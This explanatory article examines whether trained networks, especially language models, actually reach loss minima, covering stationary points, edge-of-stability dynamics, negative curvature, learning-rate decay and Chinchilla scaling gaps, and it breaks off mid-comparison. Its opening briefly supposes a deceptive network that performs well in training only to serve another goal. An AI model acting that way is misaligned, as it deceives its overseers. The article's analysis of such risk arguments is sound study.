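# Do trained neural networks sit near loss minima, and does it matter for AI risk arguments?

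## What it means for a network to be near a loss minimum

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In many arguments about dangerous AI, people write as if training finds the network with the lowest loss its design permits. Whether training even gets near a minimum depends on the definition, and people use "near a minimum" for at least five different conditions. A network can meet some of these conditions and be far from meeting others.

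This matters to people who worry about AI because a network's behaviour comes from whatever training selects for, not from line-by-line programming. If training always found the network with the best score, an argument that this network would be deceptive (for example, performing well in training only as a means to some other goal) would apply directly to real systems. The argument needs another step if training stops short of the best score.

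### How training moves the weights

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining. The network takes the start of a passage and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss on that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for 1 in 100. The average loss over the training text is the cross-entropy loss.

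The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, subtracts the result from the weights, and repeats. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, but if it is too large, each step overshoots the region of low loss and the loss can rise. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over every training example, which takes far too much computation for a large text collection, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which makes a noisy estimate of the gradient from a small random batch at each step.

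After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning. The network attempts a task, such as answering a question or writing a program, and a person, a second network or an automatic test scores the result. The score is the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

### Stationary points, saddles and minima

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Exact gradient descent would stay there, even if the loss is high. A saddle is a stationary point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* gives the example of x² − y², which has zero gradient at (0, 0) but increases along x and decreases along y. A local minimum is a stationary point from which no small change of the weights lowers the loss. A global minimum has the lowest loss of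 any setting of the weights.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, helps distinguish saddles from minima. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions; for x² − y² they are 2 and −2. If every eigenvalue at a stationary point is positive, the surface curves upwards in every direction and the point is a local minimum. A single negative eigenvalue rules that out, because the surface curves downwards in the corresponding direction. If none are negative but some are zero, the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether the point is a minimum. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has a billion eigenvalues, and the same chapter concludes that in high dimensions saddles are more likely than local minima.

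### Five questions in one phrase

Someone who claims that a trained network is near a minimum could be answering yes to any of these:

1. Is the gradient of the training loss about zero? The training loss is the average error on the training examples.
2. Is the network at a local minimum, so that no small change of its weights lowers the training loss?
3. Is the training loss about as low as the architecture allows? The architecture is the fixed layout of the network, as opposed to its weights.
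4. Is the population loss about as low as the architecture allows? The population loss is the expected error on fresh examples from the same source.
5. Is the population loss close to the irreducible loss, the part that no predictor of any kind could remove, because the data are partly random?

The last three are about a loss gap, the difference between a network's loss and some lower reference loss. A loss gap means little unless we specify the reference.

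Learning theorists use a version of this split. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, divides a trained predictor's excess error into three parts, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a long survey by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), is organised around much the same parts. In the survey's terms, optimisation error is the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest training loss the architecture allows. Statistical error comes from using a finite sample in place of the whole population. Approximation error is the gap between the architecture's lowest population loss and the irreducible loss. Two of the three styles of analysis that the survey compares set optimisation error to zero, so a good deal of theory assumes that training finds the lowest training loss.

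### How far apart the answers can be

A simple example is the loss L = ½(100x² + 0.01y²), which has only two weights, x and y. Its surface is a long, narrow bowl with one minimum, at (0, 0), where L = 0. The gradient is (100x, 0.01y) and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, so the bowl is steep along x and almost flat along y.

| Point | Size of gradient | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
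| (0, 10) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (0.01, 0) | 1 | 0.005 |

The point whose gradient is ten times smaller has a loss gap a hundred times larger, so using the gradient to judge which point is nearly finished would give the wrong answer.

The same bowl shows why training can look finished long before it is. A learning rate above 0.02 would make x overshoot by more at every step, so we use 0.01. From (0.01, 0), gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. From (0, 10), each step shrinks y by only 0.01%, so it takes about 23,000 steps to bring the loss down to 0.005. Bottou and Bousquet state that, for bowl-shaped losses in general, the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 10,000 here.

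In real networks too, training can make progress without the gradient shrinking much. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the size of the full gradient, computed over all the training data, during several training runs. It fell for an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset and for the language model BERT, as theory expects. For GPT-2 it hardly fell, though training kept making progress, and on the larger ImageNet dataset it rose. A flat loss curve doesn't prove that the weights have reached a minimum either. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) trained a network of about 820,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Its error reached zero by the hundredth pass through the data, but the weights kept moving through a flat region afterwards. This was a small network on an easy task, where zero error is achievable, and Lipton suggested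 that the weights might settle on harder data.

A local minimum can also be a poor one. The textbook chapter plots x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2, a curve with a shallow valley near x = −0.27, at a height of −0.18, and a deep one near x = 1.09, at −1.05. Gradient descent from x = −0.5, with small steps, ends in the shallow valley and stays there. This example doesn't show whether neural networks have such valleys. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) discusses deep networks whose layers are all linear, a simplified family that has none. These networks have saddles, but every local minimum is also a global one.

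Now suppose that the population loss is x·cos(πx), and that random variation in the training sample adds a ripple, 0.2·cos(5πx), to give the training loss. (These values can be negative, but only differences matter.) The training loss is lowest near x = 1.02. A perfect optimiser would stop there, with a training loss gap of zero, but its population loss would still be about 0.03 above the minimum. Bottou and Bousquet argued that because the training loss only approximates the population loss, minimising it very accurately is often a waste of computation, and that when computing time is the main constraint, stopping early and processing more examples can give a better predictor.

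The lowest population loss an architecture allows can be far above the irreducible loss. For example, a source might have two equally common contexts, with "yes" as the next token 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. An architecture that cannot tell the contexts apart does best by always giving "yes" a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats, while the irreducible loss is 0.33 nats. With enough data, such a network can be at the global minimum of both its training loss and its population loss, with a gradient of zero, and still have about twice the loss of an ideal predictor.

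Nobody knows the irreducible loss of real text directly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) estimated the irreducible loss for images and video by fitting curves to the losses of increasingly large models, but could not get a meaningful estimate for language. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates to a figure of 0.593 bits per byte (another unit for cross-entropy) for text, compared with 0.638 for the best public model in the comparison.

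Some answers imply others. A network exactly at the irreducible loss also has the lowest population loss its architecture can reach. If the loss is smooth and the weights can move in any direction, the gradient is zero at a global minimum. But a loss near the minimum doesn't guarantee a gradient near zero. The point (0.01, 0) in the bowl has almost the lowest possible loss and has a gradient of 1.

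### When there is no minimum to be near

Unlike the losses in the examples so far, cross-entropy often has no lowest point. For example, a classifier with one weight w might give the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its loss is then log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. A larger w always lowers the loss, and no finite w brings it to zero.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in the general case. Their data are linearly separable, meaning that some set of weights w* puts every training example on the correct side of the line between the classes. The loss then has no stationary point at any finite weights, because a small step in the direction of w* raises the score of the correct answer on every example and so lowers each example's loss.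 The slope in that direction is therefore negative, and the gradient cannot be zero.

Gradient descent then runs for ever. After t steps the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, while the weights have grown as the logarithm of t. The gradient and the loss gap (measured against zero, the lower limit of the training loss) both shrink towards zero, but the weights never reach a local minimum or get any closer to one. Their direction does converge, though only at a logarithmic pace, to that of the separating line with the widest margin, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples.

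The theorem covers linear classifiers and a few restricted cases of deep networks. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about research practice in machine learning, Lyu and Li extended it in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Soudry and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) and saw much the same pattern. The validation figures come from images held out of training, so they estimate performance on the population.

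| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.54 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

Training loss fell by a factor of more than 3,000 while validation loss more than doubled. The network still misclassified fewer new images at the end than at the start, although rising validation loss is usually taken as a sign that a network is getting worse. Growing weights make the network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. So a network can be about as good as it gets even when its population loss is not near its lowest.

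Text is not separable in the same sense, since one context can have many continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that the loss can still lack a minimum at finite weights. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the training text might contain "doctor" or "lawyer" but never "run". To match the training frequencies exactly, a model must give "run" a probability of zero, but the formula that turns the model's outputs into probabilities never produces zero from finite weights. In the paper's linear model, under conditions that let the loss approach its floor, one component of the weights converges to a finite value and the rest grows without limit.

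Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which restores a finite minimum in the one-weight example. In other networks it removes minima. Some architectures normalise the signals between layers, so the overall scale of certain weights makes no difference to the output. Shrinking those weights then always reduces the penalty without changing the fit. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that, in such networks, a loss with this penalty has no stationary point unless those weights are zero.

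### Reward has the opposite sign

Reinforcement learning raises reward, while pretraining lowers loss. This makes very little mathematical difference, because the negative of the reward can serve as a loss, and each of the five questions has a counterpart for reward. Is the gradient of the expected reward about zero? Can any small change to the weights raise the expected reward? Is the reward on the training tasks the highest the architecture allows? Is the reward on fresh tasks also the highest the architecture allows? Is it close to the most that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) could earn?

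## Whether trained weights sit where the loss surface is flat

Researchers can answer the first two questions, whether the gradient is zero and whether the weights are at a local minimum, by measurement, because both depend only on the loss surface around the trained weights. The answer to both is mostly no for language models and for image classifiers trained on large datasets. The clearest exceptions are small networks trained on data they can fit almost perfectly.

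In this literature, "flat" can mean that the loss surface has no slope (the gradient is zero) or that it has little curvature (the eigenvalues of the Hessian are small). An even hillside can be steep but have little curvature. In phrases like "flat minima" and "flat regions", "flat" usually means low curvature, which is not evidence that training has finished.

### Gradients that stay large after the loss settles

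Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. They used the usual schedule of 90 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch stretch, the training loss levelled off, but the gradient norm (the length of the full gradient vector) stayed roughly constant.

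There are some dull explanations for this, and Zhang and colleagues checked them:

- The steps might be too large. They repeated the run at constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient norm did not approach zero in any of these runs, and smaller learning rates gave larger norms.
- The run might be too short. They extended the 0.01 run to 300 epochs. The loss made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm still did not shrink.
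- ResNet-101 contains functions with kinks, where the gradient jumps. Transformer-XL, a language model without such kinks, showed the same pattern even more clearly on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
- The measurement might be wrong. A norm estimated from a sample of the data is too large on average, because sampling noise adds length to the vector. On ImageNet the estimate fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.70 with the largest, about 160,000 images. But the last three estimates were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, so it had almost stopped falling while well above zero.

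On CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset, the gradient norm of a ResNet did go to zero. We should expect this when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. Each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability the network gives to wrong answers, so if that probability goes to zero and the weights stay bounded, the gradient goes to zero too. ResNet-101 does not fit ImageNet this well, and a language model cannot fit ordinary text this well when the same context has several continuations.

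*Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024), an earlier version of *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*, reports the same split between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a smaller network, ResNet-18. Its language models fit the pattern less well. BERT's gradient norm fell even though training ended before one full pass through the dataset, so the model could not have memorised it. GPT-2's norm hardly fell. A gradient norm can fall without reaching zero, but whether a network can fit its data exactly is probably not the only thing that matters.

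### How the loss can settle while the weights keep moving

If the gradient is not zero, each step should lower the loss, so why does the loss stop falling? The answer is that a noisy step has two effects. Write η for the learning rate, g for the true gradient, G for the typical length of the noisy gradient that training uses, and C for the curvature along the step. The slope lowers the loss by about η|g|² per step. The curvature raises it by about ½η²CG², because a noisy step partly climbs the sides of whatever valley the weights are in. When the two effects cancel, the average loss stops changing and

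|g|² = ½ηCG²,

which is not zero. Zhang and colleagues reach a relation of this form, up to the factor of ½, by an argument that they call heuristic. It seems to imply that a small enough learning rate would make the gradient vanish. In their ImageNet runs, however, both the curvature and the noise grew when they lowered the learning rate, and the gradient norm went up.

Even without noise, training can fail to settle at a point where the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues ran exact gradient descent on the function 100·sin(θ₁)·sin(θ₂). With a learning rate of 0.01, it quickly reaches a point where the gradient is zero, but with 0.04 it ends up jumping between a few points forever. The gradient is not zero at any of them, but the share of time spent at each one settles, so the average loss over many steps settles too.

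Zhang and colleagues propose describing real training by the distribution of weights across many runs. If thousands of copies of one training run each used different random batches, every copy's weights would keep moving, but the distribution of weights across the copies could stay the same. Mathematicians call a distribution that one more step leaves unchanged an invariant measure. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for networks with weight decay and suitable starting weights, the average change in loss per step shrinks towards zero at a rate of about 1/√n after n steps. The proof doesn't establish how low the loss is, so a good network or a bad one can have a flat loss curve.

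### The edge of stability

The hopping in this example occurs because the learning rate is too large for the curvature. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training itself brings ordinary networks into this situation.

On a bowl-shaped loss, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction with eigenvalue a by 1 − ηa. If a is less than 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the distance shrinks. If a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Cohen and colleagues use a bowl with eigenvalues 20 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.09, the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, so gradient descent converges. With 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the weights diverge along the steep direction even though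 they still converge along the shallow one.

A network's loss surface is not one fixed bowl, and its curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues use "sharpness" for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and they describe the following sequence:

1. While the sharpness is below 2/η, training tends to raise it. In an image network on CIFAR-10, trained with almost infinitely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.
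2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights start to bounce along the steepest direction, further with every step. In a small network with η = 0.01, and so a threshold of 200, the loss spiked about 215 steps after the crossing.
3. On a bowl the weights would now diverge. In a real network the sharpness stops rising and hovers at 2/η or just above it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

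This third stage is the edge of stability. One possible reason the weights don't diverge is that the surface levels off further out. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* illustrates this with the bowl 20x² + y² and a learning rate slightly above the threshold. Gradient descent diverges on this bowl, but when the sides are flattened and the bottom is left unchanged, the weights bounce around within a bounded region.

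The learning rate limits the sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability. Training can avoid the edge with a tiny learning rate, but it is slow. In one of their experiments it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000, and for standard networks on CIFAR-10 the required learning rates were too small to be practical.

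The learning rate η also limits which minima exact gradient descent can reach. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* proves that, apart from a negligible set of starting points and under mild technical conditions, gradient descent cannot converge to a stationary point whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, or to one with a negative eigenvalue. The weights could therefore be right next to a very sharp minimum and still not settle in it. In the idealised case, networks with normalisation and weight decay have no stationary point unless some weights are zero. In practice, designers add a small constant ε to the normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. This creates some stationary points, but their sharpness is around 1/ε, which is far too high for gradient descent to converge to them at a normal learning rate.

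### Negative curvature in language models

Cohen and colleagues computed exact gradients on small image tasks, but language models train on random batches with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 3,000 saved checkpoints from over 100 training runs of GPT-style models with 43 million to 787 million weights.

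They consistently found negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curved downwards in some directions, so these models were not at a local minimum. The downward curvature was mild, though. Once the learning rate had warmed up from zero at the start of training, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one.

Sampling can make curvature appear negative where it isn't. The lowest eigenvalue computed from one batch is, on average, lower than the lowest eigenvalue for all the data, because the calculation picks the direction with the lowest curvature in that batch. Cai and colleagues developed an estimator that combines many batches to avoid this bias. They also measured the curvature after AdamW's rescaling of the steps, which changes the size of negative eigenvalues but cannot create them.

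To test for the edge of stability, Cai and colleagues replaced the loss near each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation, added just enough upward curvature to cancel the negative eigenvalues, and simulated training at various multiples of the actual learning rate. A model is at the edge if the simulation stays bounded up to about the actual learning rate and diverges just above it. Most of the checkpoints were at the edge. Small batches moved training away from it, as did a large enough cut in the learning rate. After a smaller cut, the curvature sometimes rose until training was at the edge again. Negative eigenvalues remained widespread at all the batch sizes and learning rates they tried, so even training that had left the edge had not reached a minimum.

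Some measurements exist for larger models, but they cover only sharpness. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, estimate it with little compute by finding the smallest step along the current update that would increase the loss. They found that sharpness keeps rising through the training of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In smaller models, sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed level while it was constant, and rose again as it decayed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, also saw an early fall in sharpness, which they contrast with the steady rise in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible if sharpness first falls and then rises, which Kalra and colleagues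 describe as the usual course of training.

### How far "A Defense of the Quadratic Model" disagrees

Cai and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation to a language model's loss fails at every learning rate, because negative curvature makes the simulated weights diverge. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, report that a quadratic approximation works fairly well. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint, they trained for another 10% on a quadratic approximation to the loss and compared the results with the real run. From the 90% checkpoint, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth for at least 8.4% of training, out of a possible 10%. From the 10% checkpoint, it did so for at most 0.3% of training.

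The teams used different quadratics, which explains most of this conflict. The Hessian is the sum of two matrices. One, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the curvature that remains if we treat the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights, and it has no negative eigenvalues. The other comes from the outputs' nonlinear dependence on the weights and can have negative eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues deliberately kept only the Gauss–Newton matrix, so the success of their approximation isn't evidence that negative curvature is absent. It does suggest that negative curvature contributes little to a model's short-term progress late in training.

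Two disagreements remain.

| | Cai and colleagues | Meterez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Negative eigenvalues, after the optimiser's rescaling | Up to about a tenth of the largest positive one | As large as the positive ones at batch size 64, much larger at 1,024 |
| Edge of stability with small batches | Absent | Present, to within a factor of two |

Meterez and colleagues traced the extreme negative eigenvalues to one type of layer and suspect that they come from neurons that almost never activate. Such a neuron gets almost no gradient, so the optimiser divides by a number close to zero and greatly magnifies the curvature in that direction. The teams also used different weight decay and different averaging in the optimiser, which may explain some of the discrepancy in the eigenvalues' size.

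Meterez and colleagues point out that Cai and colleagues' simulations ran for at most 50 steps. With small batches, that covers very few tokens, and an instability may need longer to appear. Meterez and colleagues ran their own simulations for up to 10% of the training budget, which makes their result more convincing on this point, although they had to remove the most extreme 1% of text sequences because nearly every simulation diverged otherwise. They were responding to an earlier version of Cai and colleagues' work, but the October 2026 version still reports that the edge disappears with small batches.

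Neither dispute supports the idea that language models end up at local minima, because both teams found negative eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues reported the stronger negative curvature.

### Looking for stationary points directly

Older research searched for stationary points, also called critical points, and measured the curvature there. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye et al., 2020) showed that the search methods can fail in a misleading way.

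A common way to look for stationary points is to minimise the squared gradient norm, ½|g|², instead of the loss. Its gradient is Hg, the Hessian multiplied by the gradient, so the search stops wherever Hg is zero. This happens at stationary points, where g is zero, but also wherever g is nonzero and points in a direction without curvature. For example, the function x + x³/3 has slope 1 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1 and the second derivative is zero. A search for the smallest gradient would stop there, even though x = 0 is not a stationary point.

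Frye and colleagues found that methods for finding critical points of neural network losses often end up in or pass through regions where the search can stall even though the gradient is not zero. This casts doubt on earlier claims about those critical points, including some of the evidence that bad local minima are rare. A stalled search is weak evidence of a critical point unless the remaining gradient is very close to zero.

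Some very small language models seem to reach a minimum. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with about 600,000 parameters on an artificial task. Each six-character string had K possible answers, and a two-character selector determined which one was right. The model first learned to spread its probability evenly over the K answers and ignore the selector. The loss then stayed at log K (about 3.0 for K = 20) for thousands of steps before dropping to nearly zero.

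The plateau was a saddle, though it could look like a minimum on the loss curve. For K = 20, the largest eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, so the downward curvature along the escape direction was hundreds of times weaker than the curvature in the steepest direction. The weights moved almost at random until they escaped. Higher learning rates prolonged the plateau, which lasted 3.6 times as long at the highest rate that worked as at the lowest. After the loss dropped, the smallest eigenvalue became slightly positive, at about 0.0001, and Sahasrabudhe calls this the first genuine local minimum of the run.

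That description may be a little too strong. The method used to estimate the smallest eigenvalue tends to overestimate it when it has not fully converged, and 0.0001 is very close to zero. Every input also has one right answer, so, as with the one-weight classifier, the cross-entropy has no exact minimum at finite weights unless we count the weight decay as part of the loss. Still, this is about as close to a local minimum as anyone could expect training to get, and it required a tiny network and a task with no randomness in the answers.

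### What learning-rate decay reveals

The measurements so far describe the loss surface right around the weights. Lowering the learning rate late in training shows how much lower the loss can go when the weights move only a little further. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it near the end, and the loss then drops quickly.

Wen and colleagues (2024) explain this drop by describing the loss surface as a river-valley landscape, with steep walls on both sides and a river along the bottom that slopes gently downhill. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the walls while they drift downstream. Lowering the rate lets them sink towards the river but slows the drift.

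A simple version is the loss L = 50x² − 0.01y, with walls along x and a river that flows towards larger y. If random batches add noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the gradient along x, and the learning rate is 0.01, each step replaces the old value of x with fresh noise of typical size 0.04. This keeps the loss 0.08 above the river on average, while the drift downstream lowers it by only 0.000001 per step. If the learning rate is then cut to 0.001, the loss is on average only 0.005 above the river within about 20 steps. At the original learning rate, the drift would take about 75,000 steps to lower the loss by the same amount.

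Averaging the weights has a similar effect without changing the learning rate. The mean of 100 successive values of x is about a tenth the size of a single value, so the loss of the averaged weights is 0.0008 above the river. Using batches ten times as large would cut the variance of the noise to a tenth and lower the average height to 0.008.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the loss drops in real models. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, either at a constant learning rate to the end or with a final decay to zero. Without the decay, the validation loss was 0.071 higher for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.113 higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. Just before the decay, then, the models' loss was still well above what a short stretch of further training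 could reach.

Other results fit the valley picture. Tran and colleagues checked whether moving further in the direction of the last step would raise or lower the loss. In almost all their deep-learning experiments, it would have raised the loss on average, as we would expect if the weights keep overshooting from one wall of the valley to the other. GPT-2 was an exception on one dataset, but not after they shuffled the data. Zhou and colleagues found that increasing the batch size late in training works about as well as lowering the learning rate, which makes sense if both work by reducing noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved a general version of the effect. If the cloud of weights has settled but does not consist of stationary points, one step with a small enough learning rate lowers the average loss.

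The simple valley has the same sharpness everywhere, but in real models the sharpness rises as the learning rate decays. Yano and colleagues found that their decayed models were in sharper regions than the ones with a constant learning rate. Part of the drop may therefore come from entering narrow regions that a high learning rate could not enter, as in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, and only part from settling to the bottom of the same valley. Meterez and colleagues found a similar limit with weight averaging. Averaging should remove the noise very effectively on a quadratic loss, but their approximations tracked the real model poorly when they combined a constant learning rate with averaged weights.

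Decay does not necessarily take the weights to a minimum, because the river slopes. In the example, the gradient on the river is 0.01 and there is no minimum anywhere, however small the learning rate becomes. Yano and colleagues call the end points minima, but a sharpness measurement cannot establish that. Zhou and colleagues assume in their theory that, late in training, a model stays near a global minimum with only upward curvature. The negative eigenvalues in Cai and colleagues' models show that this is at best an approximation. Measurements around a single point also cannot show how much loss remains further downstream.

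Developers may not want the lowest pretraining loss they can get. When Yano and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples of good answers to instructions, the models pretrained without learning-rate decay did better, even though they had finished pretraining with higher loss. Averaged over three benchmarks, they scored 0.3 points higher than the best decayed model at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points higher at 8 billion. These differences are small, especially at 1 billion.

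## How much loss compute-optimal training leaves

To estimate how much lower the loss would go with much longer training, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a curve to the final losses, and extend the curve to unlimited text. This mainly addresses the fourth question, whether the population loss is about as low as the architecture allows. The models usually see each passage no more than once, so even their training loss measures error on fresh examples.

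### Why developers stop early

Training a model with N parameters (weights) on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer who doubles the number of tokens must halve the size of the model. More parameters and more tokens both lower the loss, but with diminishing returns, so the lowest loss comes from a balance between them. Researchers call training at that balance compute-optimal. A compute-optimal model could still learn from more text, but its developer stops because the same computation would lower the loss more if used on a larger model.

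Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss as the sum of a term that shrinks with model size and a term that shrinks with the number of training steps. Under this fit, the best use of any amount of compute is to stop training when the loss is about 10% above what the same model would reach with unlimited training. They estimated that researchers usually trained to within 2%. Stopping at 10% instead, with a model 2.7 times as large, would give the same loss with 65% less compute.

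In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) agreed that large models should stop short of their lowest possible loss, but found that they needed much more text than Kaplan and colleagues had advised. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the disagreement to learning rates. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and treated the losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down, as the losses of shorter runs. Those losses were higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached.

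The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-3 and Gopher had trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with Chinchilla, which used the same computation as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

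### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the final losses of more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the irreducible loss.
- A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model with N parameters. It shrinks as the model grows. E + A/N^α is the floor for a model of that size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. In the learning theorists' terms, it combines optimisation error and statistical error. This is the loss gap between a model and its floor.

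The formula also gives the best balance between size and data. If we replace D with C/(6N), where C is the budget, and set the derivative with respect to N to zero, we get

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that α and β are nearly equal, which keeps the best number of tokens per parameter nearly constant at every budget. It also makes the last two terms of the formula nearly equal, so about half of a compute-optimal model's loss above E comes from too little training. This share stays the same as budgets grow, though the amount shrinks.

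### The gap for Chinchilla

The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the three terms are about 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, so unlimited text could lower the loss by about 0.16 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). That would raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token by a factor of about 1.17, averaged geometrically over the text.

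This figure is probably too high. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849, which makes a difference when D is so large. They also found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early, some way from the minimum, as the original team confirmed. The new coefficients are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the gap for Chinchilla is about 0.08 nats, or 4% of its loss floor of 1.90.

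The refit is also more consistent with other evidence. It implies that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches what Hoffmann and colleagues found by two other methods and used for Chinchilla, whereas the original coefficients imply about 70. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a different dataset, C4, and its coefficients also give a gap of about 0.08.

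With the refit, we can compare three ways to spend Chinchilla's budget. The last is close to what Gopher's developers did.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 12.3 trillion | 0.173 | 0.034 | 2.024 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

The smallest model is nearest its own floor but has the highest loss of the three. A developer who only wants a low loss has no reason to train a model close to its floor. Getting closer also takes many more tokens, about 6.7 times as many to halve the data term.

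### Training past the compute-optimal point

Developers usually care about the cost of running a model as well as its loss. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs almost nine times as much compute per token as an 8-billion-parameter one. If many people are going to use a model, it can be cheaper overall to make it small and train it for far longer than the compute-optimal rule suggests.

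Meta's Llama 3 models are an example. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists their training data as 15.6 trillion tokens, and the smallest of them has about 8 billion parameters. Here is the data term for a model of that size with 15 trillion tokens, compared with Chinchilla:

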